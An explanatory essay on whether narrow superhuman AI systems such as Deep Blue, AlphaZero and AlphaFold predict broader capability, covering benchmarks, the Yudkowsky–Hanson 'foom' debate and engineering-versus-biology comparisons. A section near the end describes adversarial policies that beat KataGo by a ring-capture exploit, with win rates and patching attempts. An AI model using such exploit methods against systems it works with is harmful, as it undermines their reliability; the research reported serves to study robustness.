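# Whether Narrow Superhuman AI Capabilities Predict General Capability Profiles

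## What does it mean to predict an AI's other abilities from one it excels at?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ widely in how many things they can do. DeepMind's program AlphaGo plays the board game Go about as well as the strongest human players or better, and does nothing else. A large language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text and writes replies to requests, can write working software, translate a letter and solve mathematics problems, all with the same trained network. Someone who knows only that a system excels at one task therefore knows rather little about what else it can do.

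People infer someone's other abilities from one that person excels at, and the inference is often right. A person who solves hard mathematics problems can almost certainly also read a newspaper and find the way home. Whether the same inference works for AI depends on the system and on what is being predicted.

### Specialised systems and general-purpose models

A specialised system, or narrow AI, is a machine or program built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building machines with the full range of human abilities, defines narrow AI similarly and adds that it cannot transfer what it has learned to other work. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give two examples in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. A self-driving car with a chessboard in full view of its camera could not submit a valid move,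 and the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

A general-purpose model is a single trained system, today usually a large language model, that people use for many unrelated tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes systems adaptable to a wide range of tasks, but excludes self-driving cars as narrow.

Allowing for adaptation makes the line between narrow and general AI less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, as general-purpose. It does so because researchers can adapt models like it to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where a small molecule will bind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) groups an earlier version of AlphaFold with AlphaGo as superhuman in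 a single domain. Both classifications are defensible, since a biochemist sees several tasks where most other people see one, and nobody has a neutral way to count them.

Researchers usually compare systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. A capability profile lists a system's levels of performance across a stated set of tasks or abilities, so it depends on which set is chosen. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) discusses sets of cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, and tasks for which customers use the models. (A profile is "jagged" when its strengths and weaknesses differ markedly from the human pattern.) The leading cognitive schemes have ten to twenty headings, while one European catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000. A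 model may have an even profile across ten kinds of programming problem but will have a very uneven one if ten kinds of housework are added. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that when someone claims an AI is human-level, its performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, which the party making the claim picks.

### Superhuman at what, and compared with whom?

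"Superhuman" means better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions. The word has no definite meaning without the task and the comparison group.

The best-known scale, from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), sorts AI systems into levels by how well they perform and how broad they are. Its top level, superhuman, requires a system to outperform 100% of humans, and the level below it requires the 99th percentile. The percentiles are among adults who already have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) cites this scale and reports AlphaGo as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else, but the scale's own table, which *Position* describes as approximate, puts AlphaGo one level lower.

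Other researchers use different comparison groups. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues (2026) accept either average adults or experts, but prefer experts where safety or economic consequences are at stake. The same model can perform far better than a representative sample of adults and far worse than experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, therefore requires developers who include a human baseline to report the number of participants and their qualifications. Even with those details, a model that beats everyone in a sample of fifty volunteers may still perform worse than the best person alive.

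Whether a system counts as superhuman depends as much on the conditions of the comparison as on the people it is compared with. A pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplying twelve-digit numbers compared with a person using a pencil, but only equal to a person using another calculator. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to work with the same instructions, response format and tools. Genewein and colleagues face a harder version of this problem, because better technology keeps raising the human standard. Their definition of superintelligence fixes that standard by requiring a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Nobody could run that comparison, but it does specify which people the system must outperform and what technology they have.

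### Three different inferences

The claim that computers will soon diagnose disease because they have beaten people at Go can be read in three ways. If it is about the Go program itself, it is false. If it is about other programs of the same period, it depends on whether the methods behind the Go program also suit medical data. If it is about future technology, it may turn out true even if no Go program ever learns any medicine. People arguing about AI often switch between these readings, but each needs its own evidence.

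Predicting a system's other abilities from one of them requires data on many systems and many tasks, showing how often systems that do one task well also do another well. Data about people cannot replace this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of intelligence tests, whose puzzles may correlate with some broader capacity in humans. That correlation is within one species, and a machine that solves the puzzles need not have the broader capacity. They conclude that nobody should generalise from success or failure at a single kind of task to a system's overall capacities. Their argument against applying the human correlation to machines seems right. However, machines may still have correlations of their own, which researchers can measure, and if those were strong, one good test score would be informative about a system's other abilities.

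Predicting **from one system to other systems of its time** mostly relies on the systems sharing methods. A Go program's trained network cannot translate a sentence, but the procedure that trained it might produce a good translator if given different data. The useful evidence therefore comes from applying one method to many problems. Most leading general-purpose models use one neural network design, the transformer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits with significant improvements in translation, language processing, image recognition and speech recognition. This is decent support for expecting a method that works on one problem to work on others, but the list includes only successes. A proper test would also count failed attempts, including unpublished ones, and would fix the list of target tasks before anyone knew the results.

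Predicting what later technology will do from today's successes requires trends and some idea of how long they will hold. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", the computing power available for AI after allowing for better algorithms. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, get 11.25, and round down to 10. Each factor is uncertain, and their product is more uncertain still. Predicting abilities from computing power is even harder. Scaling laws, fitted curves relating the two, have predicted well over a limited range, but Genewein and colleagues also note cases where simple versions failed. Even an accurate curve for average performance does not show the order in which particular abilities will arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects progress to continue through 2030 but leaves open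 which new capabilities will appear and whether present weaknesses will go away. It sets out four scenarios, from stagnation to acceleration.

### Why the mix of systems matters

An AI's ability at one task can predict its ability at another quite well or almost not at all, even when the two tasks stay the same. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose that 100 systems are superhuman at task A. Of these, 95 are specialised and do only A, while the other 5 are general-purpose and each have an 80% chance of being able to do task B. The chance that a system picked at random from the 100 can do B is 0.05 × 0.80, or 4%. If 90 of the 100 were general-purpose and 10 were specialised, the chance would be 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%.

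In general, let *g* be the share of general-purpose systems among those that are superhuman at A, *p* the chance that a general-purpose system can do B, and *q* the chance that a specialised one can. Then

P(B, given superhuman at A) = *g* × *p* + (1 − *g*) × *q*

In the example, *q* is zero and *p* is 0.80 throughout, so the difference between 4% and 72% comes entirely from *g*. The guess is more likely to be right than wrong when *g* is above 62.5%.

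Excelling at A can even be evidence against being able to do B. Suppose there are 900 more systems that are not superhuman at A, and 90 of them (10%) can do B. If most of the systems that excel at A are specialised, a system that excels at A is less likely to be able to do B than one that does not (4% against 10%). If most are general-purpose, it is far more likely (72% against 10%). An observer who formed a rule of thumb in either situation and applied it in the other would get the direction wrong.

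In this example, excellence at A helps predict B only by indicating what kind of system one is looking at. Once an observer knows that a system is general-purpose, the chance of B is 80% in both populations, whatever the result on A. Real general-purpose models may well behave differently, since those that are best at A may also tend to be better at B. Testing whether they do requires measured scores from those models.

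"Pick one at random" could also mean picking a random system or picking a random piece of work and looking at the system that did it. If people do 90% of their work on the 5 general-purpose systems in the first population, and those systems are equally popular, the chance that the system can do B is 72% for a random piece of work but 4% for a random system. Someone who meets AI mainly through a popular chatbot and someone who surveys industrial software could therefore disagree even if both reason correctly.

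The border between specialised and general-purpose systems is blurred, but moving it need not change the answer. Relabelling 20 of the 95 specialised systems as general-purpose raises *g* from 5% to 25%. But none of those 20 can do B, so *p* falls from 80% to 16%, and the answer is still 4%. It would be wrong only if we relabelled the systems and kept *p* at 80%.

### Matching a test, matching a faculty, replacing it in use

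Saying that an AI "can do B" can mean at least three things: it matches the output expected of a human, it has the underlying ability, or it can take over the human's work. For example, general-purpose models now pass medical licensing examinations, so they match the output that examiners expect from a human candidate. Passing doesn't establish that a model has a doctor's diagnostic judgement, or that a hospital could give it a doctor's work.

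*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. It treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring method that together stand for some phenomenon. One well-known benchmark, for example, sets grade-school word problems and checks for exact answers to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about the phenomenon. It can fail in ordinary ways. For instance, an exam that forbids calculators will use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict performance on large numbers. Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles presented any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity.

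To match a human faculty, a system would have to do as well as people in all the situations where they use that faculty, including ones no test writer thought of. Most researchers do not require it to work the same way. Burnell and colleagues define memory, attention, reasoning and seven other faculties by what a system accomplishes and stay neutral about the mechanism. They also point out that if a test of historical knowledge lets the system search the internet, a correct answer is evidence that it can search and may involve no memory at all. How the system finds the answer may not affect its score, but it matters a lot for predicting other abilities, because an internet search will not recover what a user mentioned last week in a private conversation.

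A machine replaces a human ability in use when people rely on the machine instead for some job. It can do this without matching the human ability overall. Calculators took over long multiplication in shops and offices without any wider understanding of number, because the job needed only the product. Replacement can also require more than matching human accuracy. A self-driving car must identify a hazard in time to brake, as Burnell and colleagues note, so a correct answer can still come too late to be useful. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave deployment out of the levels in their 2023 scale, because legal, social or ethical obstacles can keep a capable system out of work it could do.

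Test scores are a weak guide at this last step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Burnell and colleagues say their own proposed tests of cognitive faculties are no substitute for trying a system on the actual workflow, and that researchers still have to show how strength in each faculty relates to performance in real work.

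## What did superhuman chess, Go and protein-folding programs reveal about later AI?

For several decades, chess was the standard example of something a machine could do well only if it could think. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program that could beat everyone at chess would do more than play chess. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes his prediction that these would be "programs of general intelligence", which might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

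The forecast was reasonable given the evidence at the time, because the only known strong chess players were people, all of whom could also hold a conversation.

### How Deep Blue won

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. It searched many moves ahead, trying its legal moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. At the end of each line, an evaluation function scored the position on features such as the pieces each side had left and the safety of the kings. The program then worked backwards, assuming each player would pick their best move, to score every move it could make.

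Chess programs avoid much of this work with a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. If it then considers a second move, and the first reply it examines wins a rook for the opponent, it can reject the second move without examining any other replies.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, attribute its success to a purpose-built search chip, massive parallel computing, deeper search of selected lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) reports that it searched 200 million positions a second, compared with two for Kasparov.

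Search is useful in other games, but the chip, the evaluation function and the database were useful only for chess. Davis points out that Deep Blue could not even answer simple questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. (It won't.)

One six-game match does not prove that a machine can beat every human player, but chess programs kept improving for the next two decades with much the same design, until no human could compete with them. None of them became able to discuss poetry. Hofstadter's forecast was false because he had wrongly assumed that playing chess that well required general intelligence.

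In February 1996, Deep Blue won the opening game of a match against Kasparov, who went on to win that match but lost a later one. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times article that the Spokesman-Review ran that month, quotes Hofstadter as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared it to flying without flapping one's wings. But Simon said in the same article that Deep Blue did think, because it combined brute force with some selectivity about where to search. He also admitted that he had wrongly predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and had not foreseen that brute force would bring machines level with people.

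Hofstadter changed his mind about chess but reasoned the same way about music and literature. He now said that both require a soul, and that he would find it terrible if a computer produced them at an artistic level. That reasoning has the same weakness as the 1979 forecast, because it assumes that the way people do something is the only way to do it.

Other commentators argued that Deep Blue showed no intelligence at all because it searched "blindly". McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, rejected this argument but agreed with its conclusion. He wrote that any working explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the operations of single neurons would look just as blind. He instead faulted Deep Blue for its narrowness, since it could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up. (That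 easy human tasks can be hard for machines is known as Moravec's paradox.) McDermott seems right, because a description of a system's mechanism rarely shows what else it can do. Finding out requires testing it on other tasks. Like Simon, though, he misjudged the timing of progress, telling his students after the 1996 match that it would be many years before a computer could challenge the best players.

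### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Deep Blue's builders had to put chess knowledge into the machine by hand. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of Go and random play. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to imitate expert human games, and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the procedure in a slightly more general form, which they call AlphaZero. (Reinforcement learning means learning from the results of one's own actions.) It works as follows:

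1. The network takes a board position as input and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move, *p*, and an estimate of the final result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 800 short simulations from the current position. Each follows moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that earlier simulations have rarely tried. This is Monte Carlo tree search. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
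3. The program picks a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then give the actual result, *z*.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*, and the program plays more games with the adjusted network.

In symbols, training reduces the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and the last term discourages extreme values of them.

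The procedure works because looking ahead usually improves on a first guess. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the simulations keep finding good positions after it, so 400 of the 800 try that move. Its training target is then 50%. After enough of these corrections, the network's first guess is about as good as the old search, and a new search that starts from this guess is better still.

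Go suited this procedure particularly well, so it was unclear whether it would work elsewhere. In October 2017, two readers, Zvi and gjm, argued about chess in the comments under Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). Zvi expected the method to work with almost no changes, but gjm doubted it. He argued that counting the pieces already gives a chess program much of the information it needs, so fast search should beat slow evaluation by a large network. An earlier neural-network chess program, Giraffe, had been much weaker than the conventional ones.

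In December, DeepMind published work in which Silver and colleagues ran the same algorithm on three games, with the same network design and nearly the same settings. They tested it in a 100-game match against a leading program in each game.

| Game | Possible moves the network rates | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Won, drawn, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4,672 | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
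| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 11,259 | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 362 | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero and Stockfish were not compared on equal hardware. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, and gjm estimated very roughly that the same processing power might have improved Stockfish by a similar amount. That is a fair objection to the claim that AlphaZero's method was better, but the experiment still established that the method could reach a superhuman level in chess, which gjm had reason to doubt.

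The training procedure generalised across games, but the trained networks did not. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. The chess network did not even have outputs for most Go moves. People still had to supply each game's rules and decide how to represent its boards and moves as numbers. Someone could therefore have correctly predicted from AlphaGo Zero that other programs would soon master other board games, but not that AlphaGo Zero itself could play them.

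### Why Go was easy to learn from

Go is hard because it has about 10^172 possible positions. In most other respects it is a convenient problem for a learning program, as Zvi pointed out in the same comments. Both players see the whole board, so the network's input is complete. The program has the fixed rules, so it can work out exactly which position follows from any move. Simulated games take few resources, so a program can play a great many. A person who played two games a day for sixty years would play about 44,000, while AlphaZero played 21 million, nearly 500 times as many. Finally, the rules determine the winner, so nobody has to judge.

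Silver and colleagues also list properties of Go that suit the kind of network they used. The rules are the same all over the board, depend on neighbouring points, and do not change when the board is rotated. Chess lacks all of these properties (pawns move only forwards, and a queen can cross the board in one move), but the method still worked, so they were evidently helpful but not necessary.

Medicine lacks nearly all of the basic advantages of chess and Go. A doctor sees only part of what is happening inside a patient, no rulebook gives the exact effect of a drug, a trial takes months and can do harm, and doctors may disagree about whether the treatment worked. AlphaGo Zero's procedure could not start in medicine without a good simulator of patients.

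Such lists are easy to overinterpret, however. The essay *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* gives a longer one and names the video game Dota 2 as a fairly similar problem that was then still far out of reach. Dota 2 hides part of the map from each team and runs in real time. In 2019 an OpenAI program trained by self-play on a very large scale beat the reigning world champions at a restricted version. Easy simulation and a clear winner were apparently enough to make up for the missing information.

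### AlphaFold had data instead of self-play

DeepMind's AlphaFold shows what a program can do without a simulator. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Self-play doesn't help predict that shape, because there is no rule a computer can use to check, with little computation, whether a proposed shape is correct.

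AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, learned from protein structures in a public archive, which by then held roughly 170,000 that laboratories had worked out by experiment over about fifty years. The field also had an agreed measure of accuracy. Every two years since 1994, research groups in a contest called CASP have predicted structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The contest's main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids predicted to be close to their true positions. AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4, and researchers informally regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with an experiment.

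Success at Go only loosely predicted success at protein folding. AlphaFold 2 used neither the self-play nor the tree search of AlphaGo Zero, and its designers built a good deal of knowledge about proteins into its network. Both systems used deep neural networks and a lot of computing power, and both had an unambiguous score to optimize. Together, their successes are evidence that neural networks will do well where there is a clear measure of success and plenty of examples, or a way to generate them. They are much weaker evidence about questions such as which protein a new drug should target, where examples are few and the answer may take ten years to arrive.

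### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of AlphaGo Zero

The best-known attempt to draw a lesson about later technology from AlphaGo Zero came within days of its announcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side. His argument has five steps:

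1. AlphaGo Zero threw away everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and played better than the versions that had used it.
2. It had a simpler design than those versions, and a single company built it.
3. Go programs went in about two years from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human.
4. On Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky understood it, none of this should happen. Progress in each field should depend on accumulated knowledge and on components from many specialised companies.
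5. AlphaGo Zero lacks whatever makes people so much more general. If progress can be this fast without it, we should not expect progress to be slow and piecemeal once machines have it.

Steps 1 to 3 are mostly documented fact. Step 5 is the weak one, because Go might be a special case. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but replied that people had still needed centuries to learn it. He thought that relying on this difference required a dangerous assumption, that the real world contains facts machines cannot learn quickly.

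Hanson did not dispute that AlphaGo Zero was impressive or simple. He said that computer science has long had simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that most real problems still need complicated combinations of such tools, and that managing the complexity is most of the work, so one more tool is poor evidence that a single tool will be enough for everything. He said better evidence would come from examining how complex broad systems are, such as the human brain or, once they existed, broad AI systems. He also mentioned his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

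Large language models are the broad systems that Hanson was waiting for, and they support Yudkowsky's view on design. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued this in a comment on Yudkowsky's post after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. He pointed out that a standard network design with a great deal of computing power had beaten all sorts of specialised programs without training for their particular tasks, and had improved substantially just by getting bigger. He also noted that specialised systems were still ahead of GPT-3 on many tasks. General-purpose models have since closed much of that gap, and Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long.

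Hanson can reply that the complexity is still there, in the arrangement of GPT-3's 175 billion adjustable numbers. He may well have been right that broad ability requires a vast amount of detail. But he was wrong to expect that engineers would have to assemble that detail piece by piece, because a short training program could do it automatically.

Yudkowsky turned out to be wrong about the importance of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did better without it, but language models get most of their abilities from text that people wrote. Another commenter had predicted this in 2017, arguing that nobody can learn facts about China from personal experience without going there, so any general AI would have to learn most of what it knows from human testimony. No single project left the rest of the world behind, either. Kokotajlo later estimated that GPT-3 was a year or two ahead.

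Hanson's narrower point, that a single specialised success is weak evidence about broad systems, also holds up fairly well. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word of existing text, with no self-play or tree search. Someone extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero in 2017 would have had good reason to expect general AI to come from simulated worlds, and would have missed that it came from text prediction. Reinforcement learning did become important for language models later, above all in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, as it can in Go.

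### How superhuman Go programs lose

Yudkowsky wrote that by 2017 Go programs were so strongly superhuman that their makers were "not really bothering any more". Five years later, it turned out that amateurs could beat some of the best programs.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during training but could not see its weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

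The first adversary that researchers trained against the Go program KataGo won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by leading it to pass too early and lose on points. When the researchers added a rule against such passes, that adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained another adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

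More search helped KataGo, but not enough. The number of positions that its search visits before each move is a rough measure of how hard the program is working:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (already much stronger than the best humans) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million (over an hour per move on a good home computer) | 50 | 72% |

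The adversary beats KataGo but is not a strong Go player. It loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. A ranking of Go players by strength therefore leaves out something important, because no ranking can represent all three results.

Other superhuman Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, did much better after learning the adversary's strategy from the game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several more leading programs in the same way. Davis had said that Kasparov won the 1996 chess match by stepping outside the game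 to work out where Deep Blue was weak. The Go players did something similar, but a computer had found the weakness for them.

Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by beginning 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. Still using a form of the ring attack, it won 47% of 400 games against the new version at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. The adversary now needed more computing power for each gain in its win rate, and Wang and colleagues think that giving KataGo much more training of this kind might make the computing power needed to exploit it prohibitive.

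KataGo is still superhuman against ordinary opponents. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw. As the researchers say, Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but they chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to beat. It was superhuman by a wide margin at a game in which every training opponent was trying to win, yet its results against strong players did not predict how it would do against a weak player with an odd plan.

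## Do machines and artificial organs show which human faculties can be replaced?

Chess, Go and protein folding are a small sample of the problems on which people have tried to match nature. Engineers have also built pumps that stand in for hearts, panels that collect sunlight as leaves do, and cameras that detect light as eyes do. They have surpassed evolution in a few cases, come fairly close in others, and made almost no progress on some organs. The brain also evolved, so this record might show how well engineers will match it, and perhaps which of its faculties machines will replace first.

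Comparisons between bodies and machines go back to antiquity. In *Homo ex Machina*, Esposito (2025) recounts that Aristotle likened the movement of animals to that of automatic puppets, but cautioned that animals also have sensation and imagination. In the late nineteenth century, the philosopher Ernst Kapp proposed that every technical artefact is an unconscious projection of a human organ.

A 2020 forecast of AI progress put a number on how human engineering compares with evolution. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, known as "biological anchors", starts from the amount of computation that brains or evolution perform and estimates when someone could afford to train an AI on that scale. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of her report, explains that if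 the brain does about 10^15 operations a second, an equally capable machine might need fewer, because people design things more cleverly than blind chance does, or more, because much of biology is still far beyond human technology. Open Philanthropy looked at other problems that both evolution and engineers had worked on, and at how existing AI systems compared with animals such as honeybees. It settled on an estimate that the machine would need ten times as many operations as the brain, or 10^16 a second.

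### The comparison of artefacts with organs

The fullest version of the comparison is an unsigned document from about 2018, *How Much Worse are Human Engineered Artifacts than Evolution*. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with her report, probably wrote it. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra's chart of such comparisons credits Danny Hernandez, who drew on Christiano's research.

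The document's main finding is that human artefacts typically need 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more energy or mass than their biological counterparts to do the same thing. Manufacturing costs differ by a further 2 to 4. Its summary table gives these gaps, in orders of magnitude:

| Artefact | Measure | Compared with biology |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy cost | 3 worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy cost | 1–2 worse |
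| Solar power | Efficiency | 1 better |
| Solar power | Payback period | 4 worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Payback period | 2 worse |
| V100 computer chip | Operations per watt | 1–2 worse |
| V100 computer chip | Energy cost of manufacture | 4 worse |
| Light detector | Overall performance for its power | 3–4 worse |
| Locomotion | Energy cost | 2 worse |

(The payback period is the time something must run to collect or store as much energy as it took to make.)

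Some rows have much better support than others. For the heart, the document compares power use, which is 2.5 watts for a real one and well under 50 for an artificial one. For locomotion, it doesn't calculate energy use and only lists things to look into and a few rough facts, such as that a 20-kilogram robot arm lifts 5 kilograms while a 4-kilogram human arm lifts 20.

Cotra's forecast depended on the gap being about the same from one problem to the next, so that she could apply it to the brain. But a constant gap would not help predict which faculties machines will replace first, because machines would be equally far behind on all of them. Only the differences between rows could help with that, provided someone could explain them.

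### The dialysis calculation

A home dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts. A patient needs it for about 10 hours a week, or 6% of the time, so it uses about 170 watts on average. The document has no measurement of the kidneys' power use, so its figure of 0.5 watts is a guess. The whole body uses about 80 watts and the kidneys are perhaps 0.5% of its mass, so they would need about 0.4 watts, rounded to 0.5, if every gram of the body used energy at the same rate.

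170 ÷ 0.5 = 340

That is about 2.5 orders of magnitude, which the table rounds up to 3.

The guess about the kidneys is much too low. They use a lot of energy pumping salt back into the blood, and physiologists usually put their share of the body's resting energy use at 7 to 10%, or 6 to 8 watts. That lowers the ratio to between 20 and 30. But over a week, dialysis typically clears waste from the blood at only about a tenth to a seventh of the rate of healthy kidneys, and it makes none of their hormones. Adjusting for the lower clearance raises the ratio to about 150 to 300. The original figure was therefore roughly right, but only because two large errors cancelled out.

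The manufacturing estimate is even rougher. A dialysis machine costs about $15,000 and can serve 15 people, or $1,000 each. The document converts this to energy at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, which gives 20,000 kilowatt-hours per person. It uses the energy content of liver to estimate about 0.2 kilowatt-hours for a 150-gram kidney, which is five orders of magnitude less. It then reduces the difference to four orders of magnitude, partly because the dialysis industry has a reputation for inefficiency. Most of a machine's price pays for things other than energy, and the document acknowledges that converting money to energy could favor evolution by up to a factor of ten.

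These ratios have little bearing on whether a machine can replace kidneys. At the document's electricity price, 170 watts costs about 20 cents a day. Dialysis patients have harder lives than people with healthy kidneys mainly because they spend those ten hours attached to a machine that does only part of what kidneys do.

### The computing row, updated

The document estimates that Nvidia's V100 chip, introduced in 2017, performs 50 trillion operations a second on 300 watts, while the brain performs 1,000 trillion on 20 watts. By these figures, the brain is 300 times more efficient. The document then reduces the gap by about a factor of ten because the chip moves more data per operation than a simulated brain might need, it uses 16-bit numbers where 8 bits would probably do, and 1,000 trillion is a high estimate for the brain.

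Nvidia's B200, introduced in 2024, has an advertised peak of about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws about 1,000 watts. The document's V100 figure is 40% of that chip's advertised peak, so a fair comparison uses 40% of the B200's peak too.

| | Trillion operations a second | Watts | Trillion operations a second per watt | Brain's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 50 | 300 | 0.17 | 300 times |
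| B200 (2024) | 900 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 56 times |
| Brain (as the document assumes) | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | |

The newer chip is more than five times as efficient as the V100, so the document's final range for the V100, 10 to 100 times worse than the brain, becomes about 2 to 20 times worse for the newer chip.

Even this range is too narrow, because nobody knows how many operations the brain performs. *Biological Anchors* cites an Open Philanthropy study by Joe Carlsmith that put the figure between 10^13 and 10^17 per second. The B200 is nearly twice as efficient as the brain at the low estimate and more than 5,000 times less efficient at the high one.

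As with dialysis, efficiency matters less than it seems. Running a B200 for an hour costs about 5 cents in electricity at the document's price, so a machine could be far less efficient than a brain and still be cheaper to run than a person. The row also doesn't distinguish one faculty from another. The same chip can run a chess program or a translation program, and its operations per watt don't show which of those programs people know how to write.

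### The liver

The liver makes proteins that the blood needs to clot, breaks down drugs and ammonia, and stores energy, among many other things. No machine can replace it permanently. Existing devices filter some toxins out of the blood to keep a patient alive until the liver recovers or a donor organ arrives.

The liver does appear in the comparison, but only for storing energy. The document guesses that a fifth of the liver's machinery could turn sugar into fat at up to 1,000 kilocalories a day, so a whole liver devoted to the job could store 5,000. Building a liver takes about 2,500 kilocalories, which gives a payback period of 12 hours. The industrial equivalent turns electricity into methane and liquefies it, and needs about 20,000 hours. (That is a factor of more than 1,000, although the table gives a gap of only two orders of magnitude.)

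The document gives no figure for the liver's other functions. According to the document, many of the organ's functions are too poorly understood for anyone to plausibly replicate them, and there is a concern that this will tend to be true of exactly the hardest things biology does.

The document's average gap is unreliable because its table can include only problems for which someone has built an artefact to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true gaps between engineering and biology are spread evenly from 0 to 10 orders of magnitude, and that people build a working artefact only where the gap is below 5. The average gap among the artefacts will be 2.5, close to what the document found, while the average over all problems is 5. Someone who saw only the artefacts would conclude that engineers are usually 2 or 3 orders of magnitude behind, and would badly underestimate the gap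 for an organ that no one has yet managed to build.

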